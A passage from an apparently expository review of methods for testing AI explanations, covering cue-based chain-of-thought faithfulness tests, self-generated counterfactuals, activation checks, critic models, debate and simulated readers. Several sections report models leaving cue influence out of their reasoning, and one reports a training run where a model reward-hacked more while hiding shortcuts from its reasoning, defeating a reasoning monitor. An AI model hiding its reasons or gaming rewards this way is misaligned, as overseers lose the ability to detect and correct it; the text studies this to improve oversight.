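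Recourse validity is still a lenient measure, because it counts an explanation as valid if any change to the cited facts would lead to approval, even one the explanation never suggests. Arunkumar had a language model extract the changes each explanation proposed, and ran the rules on the application with exactly those changes. Three smaller models had been asked to tell the applicant what to change. More than 80% of their explanations proposed something usable, but the proposed changes led to approval only 17–21% of the time, while the same explanations had a recourse validity of 25–34%.

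The same test would work on a black-box model, since an evaluator can query it with the changed application. The test would show whether the decision changes, which is all a housing applicant needs. That would not be enough for the stroke models, because a change that lowers a patient's predicted risk may not make the patient safer. Arunkumar's test also does not involve the applicants, who would have to understand the advice and be able to follow it.

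## Testing a model's explanations of its own answers

A program could check the housing explanations because they concerned written rules. There are no such rules for checking a chatbot's reasons for its own answer, so researchers test those reasons against the model's behaviour or activations.

### Reasoning before the answer, justification after it

Suppose the shop gives its chatbot a multiple-choice test on consumer law. The chatbot can pick an option and then justify it, or it can write out its reasoning before picking one. Researchers call reasoning written before the answer *chain of thought*, and they call models that have learned to write a lot of it *reasoning models*.

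A language model generates each word from all the text so far, including its own, so reasoning written before an answer can affect that answer. But the text also includes the question, and something in the question can decide the answer without appearing in the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) cites two studies consistent with this. Lanham and colleagues cut off or corrupted models' reasoning and found that the models could still reach correct answers. Boppana and colleagues read models' activations and found that the models often settled on an answer early and then kept writing.

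A justification written after the answer cannot have affected it. The justification might still be accurate if the model's activations retain some record of what determined the answer and the model can put that into words. But a model that only produces good reasons for the answer could write the same sentences.

Ordinary training does little to make a model's reasoning or its justification accurate. If the reward depends only on the final answer, it is the same whether the reasoning states the real cause of the answer or leaves it out. If people rate the justification, the reward depends on how plausible they find it.

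### Adding a cue to the question

The most common test plants a known cause and checks whether the explanation mentions it:

1. Ask the model a set of questions and record its answers.
2. Ask the same questions in new conversations with a cue that points to one option, usually a wrong one. For example, add "A law professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Keep only the questions on which the model picked C with the cue and something else without it.
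4. Count how many explanations of these answers admit that the cue influenced the choice.

Say the chatbot gets 500 questions and picks the professor's option on 150 of them:

| | Answers | Explanation cites the professor |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's option only with the cue | 100 | 40 |
| Professor's option with and without the cue | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 150 | 45 |

The cue changed 100 answers and 40 of the explanations admit it, so the admission rate is 40%.

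The 50 answers in the second row don't belong in the calculation. The chatbot would have given them anyway, so an explanation that leaves out the professor is correct. Counting it as a failure lowers the rate to 45/150 = 30%. The distortion can also go the other way. If 45 of those 50 explanations had added that the professor agrees, the rate would be 85/150, or about 57%, although the chatbot is no more open about the answers that the cue really changed. In general the measured rate is

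wa + (1 − w)b,

where w is the share of counted answers that the cue changed, a is the admission rate among them, and b is how often the other explanations mention the cue. Only a says anything about faithfulness.

Some of the 100 changes may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. Repeating the questions without the cue gives an estimate of how many. If the chatbot switches to the professor's option on 10 questions without the cue, then about 10 of the 100 changes probably had another cause, and a perfectly accurate explainer would score only about 90%.

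### How often models admit the cue

The test dates from 2023, when Turpin and colleagues added biasing details to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. The details swayed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their written reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested reasoning models with six kinds of cue. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

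*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models on 498 questions with the same six kinds of cue: a professor's opinion, a previous answer to be consistent with, a visual pattern, a tag in the question's metadata, details of how a grader would score the answer, and supposedly leaked information. Across more than 10,000 answers influenced by a cue, the rate at which models admitted the influence ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's type of training and family predicted this rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to admit following a previous answer, doing so 35.5% of the time.

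These percentages also depend on the method used to classify the answers. Young reports that three automatic methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same answers. For the professor's opinion, agreement between methods fell as low as κ = 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The methods probably disagree because it is hard to decide what counts as an admission. For example, "The professor says C, and the statute supports this" mentions the cue but presents the statute as the reason. Small differences between models tested in different studies are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

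It also matters which text the evaluator reads. Reasoning models write their reasoning separately from the answer that a user normally sees. Young took the answers that had followed a misleading cue and searched both texts for words connected with it, such as "professor" or "leaked":

| Where the words appeared | Share of 10,506 answers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
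| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A company that showed customers only the final answer would therefore hide most of the evidence that a cue played a part. The share of answers with the words only in the reasoning varied widely between models, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of the 819 visible answers from GPT-OSS-120B contained them. Models were fairly open about the professor, whom they mentioned in both the reasoning and the visible answer in 58.8% of relevant cases. When the cue was leaked information, they mentioned it only in the reasoning in 62.7% of cases.

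The word search is crude, however. It counted "consistent", "pattern" and "source" as signs of a cue, but these words also turn up in ordinary reasoning. The reasoning is usually much longer than the answer, so it has more chances of an accidental match.

This analysis has the same problem as the second row of the worked example, because it counts every wrong answer that matched the cue, whether or not the cue caused it. Suppose a model gets 30% of the questions wrong without a cue and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options. Then 10% of its answers will match a cue that had no effect. For the roughly 35,000 answers in the study, that would be about 3,500, a third of the 10,506. The true number of matches that the cue didn't cause could be much lower or higher.

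When a model fails the test on a question, its explanation has left out something that probably changed the answer. The reasons the explanation does give may still have played a part, since the professor's opinion could have led the model to look for arguments for C and then rely on them. The omission also doesn't prove an intention to hide anything. An explanation that fails may even help people predict the model, which this test doesn't measure.

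A pass shows only that the model reported this cue. The rest of the explanation remains untested. The cues are also easy to spot, and are often whole sentences that the model can easily quote. A slight preference for the first option, or an assumption based on a customer's name, could influence the answer just as much and be much harder for the model to report.

### Asking what would have changed the answer

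An evaluator can also ask the model to name a cause instead of planting one. A *self-generated counterfactual* is a changed version of the input that, according to the model, would have led it to answer differently. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135. A doctor asks what would have changed the prediction, and the model replies that it would have predicted a low risk at 110.

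To test a counterfactual, the researchers give the model the altered description in a new conversation, so that its earlier answer can't influence the new one. If the prediction flips, the counterfactual is *valid*. It should also be *minimal*, meaning that no smaller change would flip the prediction, because a doctor who hears that a value of 110 would flip it will assume that 130 would not.

To measure minimality, Mayne and colleagues needed to know the smallest change that works. They used simple tasks with two to four facts per case, such as predicting from a person's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so they could ask the model about every one and find the nearest input with the opposite prediction. The distance between two inputs is roughly the average difference per fact, with each difference divided by that fact's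 full range. The *excess distance* is

d(original, model's suggestion) − d(original, nearest input that flips the prediction).

Suppose the doctor's model uses four facts and blood pressure covers a range of 100 points. Lowering blood pressure from 135 to 110 is a distance of (25/100)/4 = 0.0625. If 128 would have been enough, the smallest distance is (7/100)/4 = 0.0175, so the excess is 0.045, on a scale where 1 would span the entire data set.

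Seven models took the test, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3. When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave a valid one, averaging 97.1% on the income task, but the changes were far too large. All of o3's counterfactuals were valid, but their average excess was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the data 46% of the time. That house had four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet.

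When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models often suggested changes too small to change their answers. Validity on the income task dropped from 97.1% to 36.3%. For o3 it was about 40%, and the suggestions that worked were very close to minimal, exceeding the smallest possible change by only 0.01–0.02. Averaged over all models and tasks, the models found an exact minimal change 2.9% of the time under the first instruction and 14.9% under the second, and no model got above 32% on any task.

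When the researchers reworded the income question for Llama 3.3 70B in 50 ways, 91.4% of the suggestions that had failed still failed under every wording, so unstable predictions don't explain the failures. Changing the request or the distance measure didn't help, and more capable models did no better overall. All seven models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

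A failure on validity shows that the model made a false claim about its own behaviour. For example, a patient who worked hard to reach the suggested blood pressure would still get the same prediction. The evidence is unusually clear because no judge has to interpret the model's wording, as one does in the cue test.

A valid counterfactual that is far from the original input says little about the model. A rule that always proposes the largest house would presumably also give valid counterfactuals without any knowledge of the model, so validity scores need an explanation-free baseline, as the neuron scores did. Only a suggestion that is both valid and minimal shows that the model can locate the point at which its prediction changes. Even then, the suggestion describes the model's behavior near one input and doesn't explain how the model reaches its prediction.

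### Looking for the stated reasons in the activations

Both tests so far treat the model as a black box. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, compare the stated reasons with what happens inside it. The method covers justifications that a model writes after its answer. A second language model first extracts the concepts that the justification names as reasons. The researchers then examine the activations from when the subject model produced the answer, and check each concept there. The score is the share of concepts that pass,

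F = (number of named concepts that pass) / (number of named concepts).

One set of tests used questions with an unstated middle step, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. The model answers "Sweden" and explains that Ingmar Bergman, who directed the film, was Swedish. Bhan and colleagues used Patchscopes to translate the model's activations into text and looked for Bergman's name. They counted the explanation as faithful if the name appeared for at least one activation in the relevant part of the network.

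When the smallest Gemma 2 model answered correctly, its explanations passed 48% of the time, compared with 69% for the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. The largest model's explanations of correct answers named the right middle step 78% of the time, but the researchers found the right step in its activations only 65% of the time. The model may sometimes have gone directly from the film to the country and identified the director only when generating its explanation.

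Patchscopes, which did poorly in the earlier comparison of activation readers, may also have missed the name. False passes are possible too, because the model that reads the activation for "Persona" could supply the director's name from its training rather than from the activation.

For classification tasks, the researchers used a causal check. They computed a direction for each concept, the average activation for texts that contain it minus the average for texts that don't. Then they removed this direction from the activation step by step,

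h → h − λc, with λ going from 0 to 1,

and tested whether the probability of the model's answer moved with λ. If a model files an article under "business" and says that it did so because the article mentions a merger, removing the merger direction should affect the probability of "business".

Larger models did not reliably give more faithful explanations. For correct answers on news articles, the smallest Gemma model had 55% of its named concepts pass, compared with 96% for the middle one and 74% for the largest. On legal documents, the largest Gemma model scored 53% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong, while a small Mistral model scored 95% and 84%.

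Finding Bergman's name shows at most that the network encodes the concept, in the sense used for neuron 412. The removal check shows that the network uses the concept, as long as the direction stands for that concept and not for another that tends to occur with it. If either check fails, the reason in the explanation may be made up, or the tool may have missed a real one.

The score also doesn't account for what the explanation leaves out. If the chatbot picks C because of the professor but cites only a statute that had a slight effect, the statute passes and the score is 100%. The cue test would catch this omission but not an invented reason in an explanation that also cites the cue, so checking for both faults requires both tests.

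### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

Asking a model about itself would make most sense if it had access to its own workings that other models lack. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested for such access by training different models to explain the same subject model. They first established the right answers by experiment, then trained each explainer to predict them. The subject model stayed fixed, so "explaining itself" here means that a trained copy explains the original.

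In one task, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended in a line such as "Hint: A". Removing the hint changed the answer to about half of the questions. The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, to what. In another task, as the model completed "Paris is the capital of", the researchers replaced one of its activations with the matching activation from a sentence about Rome. The explainer had to predict the new completion.

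| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Hint removed, fully correct | Activation replaced, fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The trained copy clearly did better than the other model on both tasks. Without training, Qwen answered that the hint mattered for only 8.6% of the questions. That should have been right for most of the questions where the hint made no difference, so the 8.9% may partly reflect strict marking of its phrasing. But where the hint did matter, it gave the right new answer only about 10% of the time. Being the subject model helped Qwen little until it was trained to answer such questions.

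The third task casts doubt on whether only the model itself has this advantage. Explainers had to describe what activates given features of Llama-3.1-8B, and a language model compared their descriptions with existing ones. The trained copy scored 76.2 out of 100. Llama-3-8B, the previous version, scored 77.0, and the version tuned to follow instructions scored 77.1. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 after an extra step that translated the small model's activations into its own format. Scores seem to depend on how similar the explainer's activations are to the subject's, and closely related models also have similar activations.

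This can't fully explain the results on the hint task, where the explainer read only text. A trained copy of Qwen may do well there because it can work out how it would answer with and without the hint. But Llama was the only trained model from another family, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model related to Qwen would have done just as well.

An explainer that resembles the subject model also needs less training data. With 0.8% of the training features, the trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B reached 71–89% of its final scores, compared with 24–66% for Qwen. A copy is therefore a sensible first choice of explainer for someone who has the subject model's weights. However, the hints in this experiment all had the same simple form, and a model that has learned to report "Hint: A" might still omit other kinds of hint, such as the professor's.

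### When training penalises what the model writes

Li and colleagues rewarded statements that matched an experiment. Training can also reward or penalize the wording itself, which may change what a model writes without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example that Google found while preparing the model for release. It involves *reward hacking*, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by writing code that passes the tests and does nothing else. In one training run, a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions.

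Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

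If the signs in the solutions give a fair count, the number of shortcuts rose from every 100 at the start to about 126 by the end. Those mentioned in the reasoning fell from 89 to about 80, while unmentioned ones rose from 11 to about 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a slight improvement, or a large one if they counted words, while the behaviour got worse.

Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view. This supports Google's conclusion that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, and Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The run was small and did not feed into any released model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

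A model's reasoning may omit shortcuts even when training doesn't target the reasoning. Young notes that in Anthropic's 2025 experiments, training that rewarded only outcomes taught models to exploit hints, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. If a model's reasoning mentions few shortcuts, the model may have taken few or left most of them out. To tell which, an evaluator has to count the shortcuts in the solutions, as Google did, and then check how many of them the reasoning mentions.

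## Using language models to criticise explanations or to stand in for human readers

Every test so far needs somebody to think of what might be wrong with an explanation. Language models can do part of this work as critics. They can also act as simulators, replacing the people who would read the explanation and predict the subject model's outputs. Models cost far less than people in both roles, but they make their own mistakes.

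### A procedure for criticism

Suppose an explainer has written about the shop's classifier, "Neuron 412 fires on complaints about late delivery, stays silent on other complaints, and makes the verdict more negative." Criticism of this sentence could go as follows:

1. Split the explanation into claims that can be true or false separately. This sentence contains three.
2. Have the critic attack each claim on its own, so that one easy objection does not use up the whole critique.
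3. Require evidence that anyone can rerun on the subject model. Against the second claim, the critic might offer the review "The battery only lasts two days" and predict that the neuron will fire. Against the third, it might predict that setting the neuron to zero will leave the verdicts on twenty complaints unchanged. An objection such as "the description is vague" leads to no experiment and is at most a suggestion for editing.
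4. Run the experiments, and let a program or a person decide whether the results refute the claim. The critic should not rule on its own objections.

A program can decide a case when the evaluator has set a numerical threshold in advance, for example that the neuron must stay below a tenth of its maximum. Other cases need a person, such as whether "the courier was quick but the shop took a week to post it" is a complaint about late delivery. Rerunning the evidence is worthwhile because it can expose false reports. In the audit of the stroke models, a program rejected 60% of the reported problems it could check.

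The critic also needs evidence to check the explanation against. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge model flagged a faulty answer only when it also saw the three source passages. Likewise, a critic that sees only the sentence about neuron 412 can judge whether the sentence sounds plausible, but it needs activations or access to the classifier to judge whether the sentence is true.

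### Early results with summaries and code

The two best-known studies of critics come from OpenAI, and neither concerns explanations of models. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticise summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Paid labellers then looked for faults in summaries written by the model, by people writing honestly, or by people trying to mislead. Half of the labellers also saw eight critiques from the model.

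Labellers shown the model's critiques found about 50% more faults in about the same time. To check that they weren't just accepting bad criticism, the people who wrote the misleading summaries noted the flaw they had planted and judged the labellers' critiques. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The share of their critiques that were valid hardly changed, at 71% with help and 73% without. The model's critiques therefore helped labellers find real flaws, but they still missed more than half of the planted ones. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models can recognise a poor summary without stating what is wrong with it, so a critic model's failure to name a fault is weak evidence that an explanation is sound.

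McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied critiques of computer code rather than of summaries. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, describe each bug, and check that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts. Contractors then rated critiques of the code without knowing who or what had written them, and the researchers used the ratings to train a model called CriticGPT.

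CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 63% of the time. But CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial points much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were about as thorough as the model's own and contained fewer invented bugs. They still contained more invented bugs than critiques people wrote alone.

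CriticGPT also reviewed answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second raters who saw no critique did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference overstates how much the critiques helped raters, because the answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem were probably worse to begin with.

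Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct. The contractors had 20 minutes and saw critiques of both solutions. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find wrong ones that would fool people, and the critic usually could not find the errors either. An explainer that has learned to score highly on a test may pose the same problem, because its remaining false claims are the ones that are hard to catch.

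### What false alarms cost

Suppose a set of explanations contains 1,000 claims, 100 of which are false, and a critic produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| True claims | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The critic catches 80% of the 100 false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the 900 true ones, so only 80 of its 170 flags (47%) are right. If a person needs three minutes to check a claim, checking the flagged claims takes 8.5 hours, 4.5 of them spent on true claims. Checking all 1,000 claims would take 50 hours, so the critic saves 41.5 hours but leaves 20 false claims unchecked. Deleting every flagged claim without checking it would save the other 8.5 hours but also remove 90 true claims.

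In general the share of flags that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of claims that are false, d is the share of false claims that the critic flags, and f is the share of true claims that it flags. If a better explainer makes only 20 false claims in 1,000, the same critic flags 16 of them and 98 true ones, and only 14% of its flags are right. A person who meets six false alarms for every real fault may well stop reading the flags carefully.

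An evaluator therefore needs both error rates. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. For the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Explanations can have the same fault, as when a chatbot leaves out the professor's hint. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so we can't tell how many wrong flags an author would have had to read to find the 93 errors.

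*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured false flags. Human authors make mistakes too, so a flag on a paper without planted errors may be correct, and a panel judged which flags were clearly false. The share of false flags was under 10% for most systems, but between 11.5% and 22.7% for three of them on machine-learning papers. The share alone can mislead because it can rise while the number of false flags falls. With a more structured prompt, GPT-5.5 went from 12 false flags out of 131 (9%) to 9 out of 69 (13%), which would have left a person with fewer false flags to deal with.

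The person who checks the critic's flags also makes errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed a language-model system's ratings of teaching videos, after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts objected to 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones, and they rarely changed their own ratings afterwards. At those rates, the person in the worked example would reject only about 35 of the 80 false claims that the critic had flagged. The person should do better with evidence they can rerun, because a neuron's measured value is less a matter of opinion than the quality of a lesson.

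Checking only the flagged items also gives no count of the errors the critic missed. For its 2026 meeting, the AI conference AAAI used one language model to review papers and a second to look for faults in the reviews. People then inspected every flagged review, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). To estimate how many errors the critic missed, an evaluator should also check a random sample of unflagged claims. A sample of 100 from the 830 unflagged claims in the table would contain two or three false ones on average.

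### Critics on both sides

In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. One model might defend the sentence about neuron 412 while another attacks it. The recent controlled studies with people used factual claims and detective stories, so they provide only indirect evidence about debates over explanations of models.

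*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology. Participants first chose which of two statements they believed. In one condition they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns each, and chose again; their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another condition a single model argued for one of the statements, which might be the false one, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

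The first group initially scored below chance, so part of its gain may be a return to the average. With roughly 100 people per condition, the 9-point difference between the two final scores could also be random variation. But an earlier experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) supports the result. People judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser, especially if they already held mainstream views.

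Carro and colleagues also found that several judges voting after the debate did better than one, reaching 62.5% accuracy. Letting them discuss the debate added nothing. In a pooled sample that was 61.3% accurate overall, participants who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time.

Replacing the human judge with a language model is riskier. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. For most of the other models, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

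Human judges can also be manipulated. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used a rhetorical device, such as needless length or technical jargon, without changing the underlying evidence. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers used only devices that also swayed at least one of six language models, so ordinary persuasive writing may have a smaller effect.

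Participants were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this large difference, because there were only four stories, each with a fixed order, and two of them may have been easier.

Among the 242 people who explained their verdict, those who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Careful readers may both look for such evidence and judge better, so telling people to look for it might help less than this gap suggests. The result is still a reason to build debates about a model around experiments. The debaters defending and attacking the sentence about neuron 412 can each propose inputs, and the judge can see how the neuron responds before reading more argument.

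### Near misses that refute a description

Language models that criticise explanations have succeeded most clearly at the narrow task of finding counterexamples to feature descriptions. Suppose neuron 412 fires only on complaints about late delivery, but its description is "complaints". In a detection test with twenty activating reviews and twenty random ones, of which only one is a complaint, the description gets a balanced accuracy of ½ × (1 + 0.95) = 0.975. Replacing the random reviews with complaints about rude waiters and broken zips lowers the score to ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The correct description would score 1 in both tests.

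Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, test descriptions on near misses, which are sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. They report that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad and that near misses expose biases in existing methods. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds near misses by picking passages that do not activate the feature but do activate one with a similar direction. It also has two models from different developers, Qwen and Mistral, write descriptions and test each other's instead of their own.

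A critic can also write near misses. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that other researchers' methods would label as detecting reasoning, because they fire much more on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary web text. A program inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into text without reasoning. This alone raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and data. Many seemed to respond to words that often accompany reasoning.

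Gemini 3 Pro then acted as critic for 248 of the features that had passed. For each one it did the following:

1. It read the texts that activated the feature most and stated a hypothesis about what the feature detects.
2. It wrote texts without reasoning that fitted the hypothesis. A text counted as a false positive if it activated the feature to more than half of the maximum seen on real reasoning.
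3. It paraphrased the strongest examples of reasoning while keeping their meaning. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum.
4. It repeated this for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

For example, if a feature's maximum activation was 10, a cooking tip would have to push it above 5, and a reworded proof would have to bring it below 0.5. None of the 248 features passed as a real detector of reasoning. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down", and others responded to the formal tone of textbooks.

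This is strong evidence against the claim that any of these features fires on reasoning and on nothing else. It is weaker evidence of how often the features would mislead someone on ordinary text, because Gemini searched for the worst cases. A critic with enough attempts can probably refute almost any one-line description, so an evaluator should report how many attempts it had and also measure the error rate on natural inputs. People should also check some of the counterexamples, because the activations are measured but deciding whether a paraphrase still contains the same reasoning takes judgement. Ma and colleagues add that reasoning might be spread over many features, which a test of single features would miss.

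### When critic and explainer make the same mistakes

In the German credit data, a "critical" credit history counted in the applicant's favour, and GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. A critic model with the same assumptions about credit would miss the error, so using a different model as critic helps only if it makes different mistakes.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They did so more often when they came from the same developer, shared a basic architecture, or were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors became more similar as the models became more capable, so a stronger critic may share more of a strong explainer's blind spots.

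Even using a different type of model, such as Jev, the fixed-answer model that Chen used, may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models grading the same material repeated nearly all of Jev's high-confidence errors.

How much a second critic helps depends on how much its errors overlap with the first's. In the worked example, one critic misses 20 of the 100 false claims. Adding a second critic with the same error rates but independent errors would reduce the misses to about 4, but the two would wrongly flag about 171 true claims instead of 90. If the second critic made exactly the same mistakes as the first, they would still miss 20. In Litvak's result, the best system alone missed 29 planted errors and the whole group missed 7, so the systems' errors were only partly shared.

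Agreement between explainer and critic is therefore weak evidence that a claim is true, but disagreement is a good reason to look closer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tries to detect shared errors by looking for contradictions in models' answers, but finds that consistent shared errors produce none. An experiment on the subject model avoids this problem, because the credit model's output changes in the same direction whether or not the critic is right about credit. The explainer and critic could still both fail to suggest the experiment, but a script that tests every input feature in turn, as in the stroke audit, doesn't rely on their suggestions.

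### Simulated readers that solve the task themselves

A simulated reader tests whether an explanation helps predict the subject model's behaviour, without running a study with people. The simulator might get a few reviews with the shop classifier's verdicts, plus an explanation of how the classifier works. It then predicts the verdicts on new reviews, and its score is the share it gets right. But a language model can tell whether a review is positive or negative without knowing anything about the classifier. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, a simulator that ignores the explanation and only reads the reviews will score about 90%.

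In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested how much simulators use the explanations they get. Their subject models classified texts such as film reviews, news articles and short biographies. Half of the test texts were ones the subject model had misclassified, so a simulator that always gave the correct class would score 0.5.

Simulators that saw only the task and the class names scored above 0.7 on several data sets. To score 0.7, a simulator that matches every correct prediction must also match 40% of the subject model's errors, since ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.7. The simulators had no information about those errors, so presumably the same texts misled both models. Here again, the overlap in errors makes a simulator look as if it understood the subject model.

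The researchers then added three kinds of explanation: concepts from the subject model's activations, shown as lists of typical words; LIME scores for the words in the example texts; and written reasons. With Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator, the first two raised scores reliably but only slightly. Two other simulators gave similar results, but Llama-3.1-8B showed the reverse pattern.

The quality of the explanation also seemed to matter little. In one test the subject model had to identify people as dentists, physicians or surgeons from their biographies. One method's main concept for dentists consisted of words like "dentistry" and "teeth", while another's was "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor", which counted against the class. Both methods led to the same average score, 0.712. Explanations helped most when classes like anger and annoyance were hard to tell apart and the simulator could not easily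 solve the task alone. Telling the simulator to imitate the subject model generally lowered its score.

Poché and colleagues take this as evidence that the simulators rely mainly on prior knowledge of the task. They do not conclude that simulators make no use of the explanations, because the explanations may have contained little new information. Either way, tests with simulated readers need the same explanation-free baseline as neuron scores.

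### Explanations that give away the answer

An obvious remedy is to hide the class names. If the biographies are labelled "Class_0", "Class_1" and "Class_2", the simulator cannot just answer "surgeon" and has to work out what each label means from the examples and explanations.

This creates another shortcut, because an explanation can reveal the names. Poché and colleagues showed this with a deliberately empty explanation called *classes-as-concepts*, in which each class's only concept is its own name. When the names are visible, this explanation states only that the model predicts "surgeon" because of the concept "surgeon", but when they are hidden, it reveals that Class_0 means surgeon, so the simulator can again solve the task itself. The empty explanation scored higher than every real concept method in the test.

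Removing the class names from the explanations would not fully solve the problem, because words like "scalpel" and "operating theatre" reveal the answer almost as well. Some of these clues are legitimate, since a good explanation of a surgeon classifier may well mention scalpels. The score cannot distinguish an explanation that shows how the classifier works from one that only reveals what its labels stand for.

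Poché and colleagues recommend several changes:

- Include many inputs on which the subject model errs. With a classifier that is 90% accurate, an ordinary sample leaves an explanation at most 10 points of improvement over a simulator that solves the task perfectly. A sample with equal numbers of errors and correct answers leaves 50.
- When class names are hidden, include classes-as-concepts or a similar baseline. A method that scores no higher may only be leaking the labels.
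- Use several simulators, prefer the more capable ones, and report their results separately, since Llama's results would have disappeared in an average.
- Choose tasks that are new or difficult enough that the simulator cannot solve them from general knowledge.
- Repeat the test with enough random samples, and report the size of each improvement as well as its statistical significance.

Chen's check with shuffled descriptions would fit here too, with the explanation of a different classifier as the wrong description.

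The simulators in these experiments had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so the results may not hold for today's strongest models. A stronger simulator might make better use of an explanation, but it could also solve more tasks without one. Anyone who changes the simulator should therefore remeasure the score without explanations.

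## Testing with people whether an explanation lets them predict the model

Model simulators can score well without using an explanation, so anyone who claims that an explanation helps people has to test it on people. The most common test measures simulatability by comparing how often participants correctly predict the subject model's outputs with and without the explanation.

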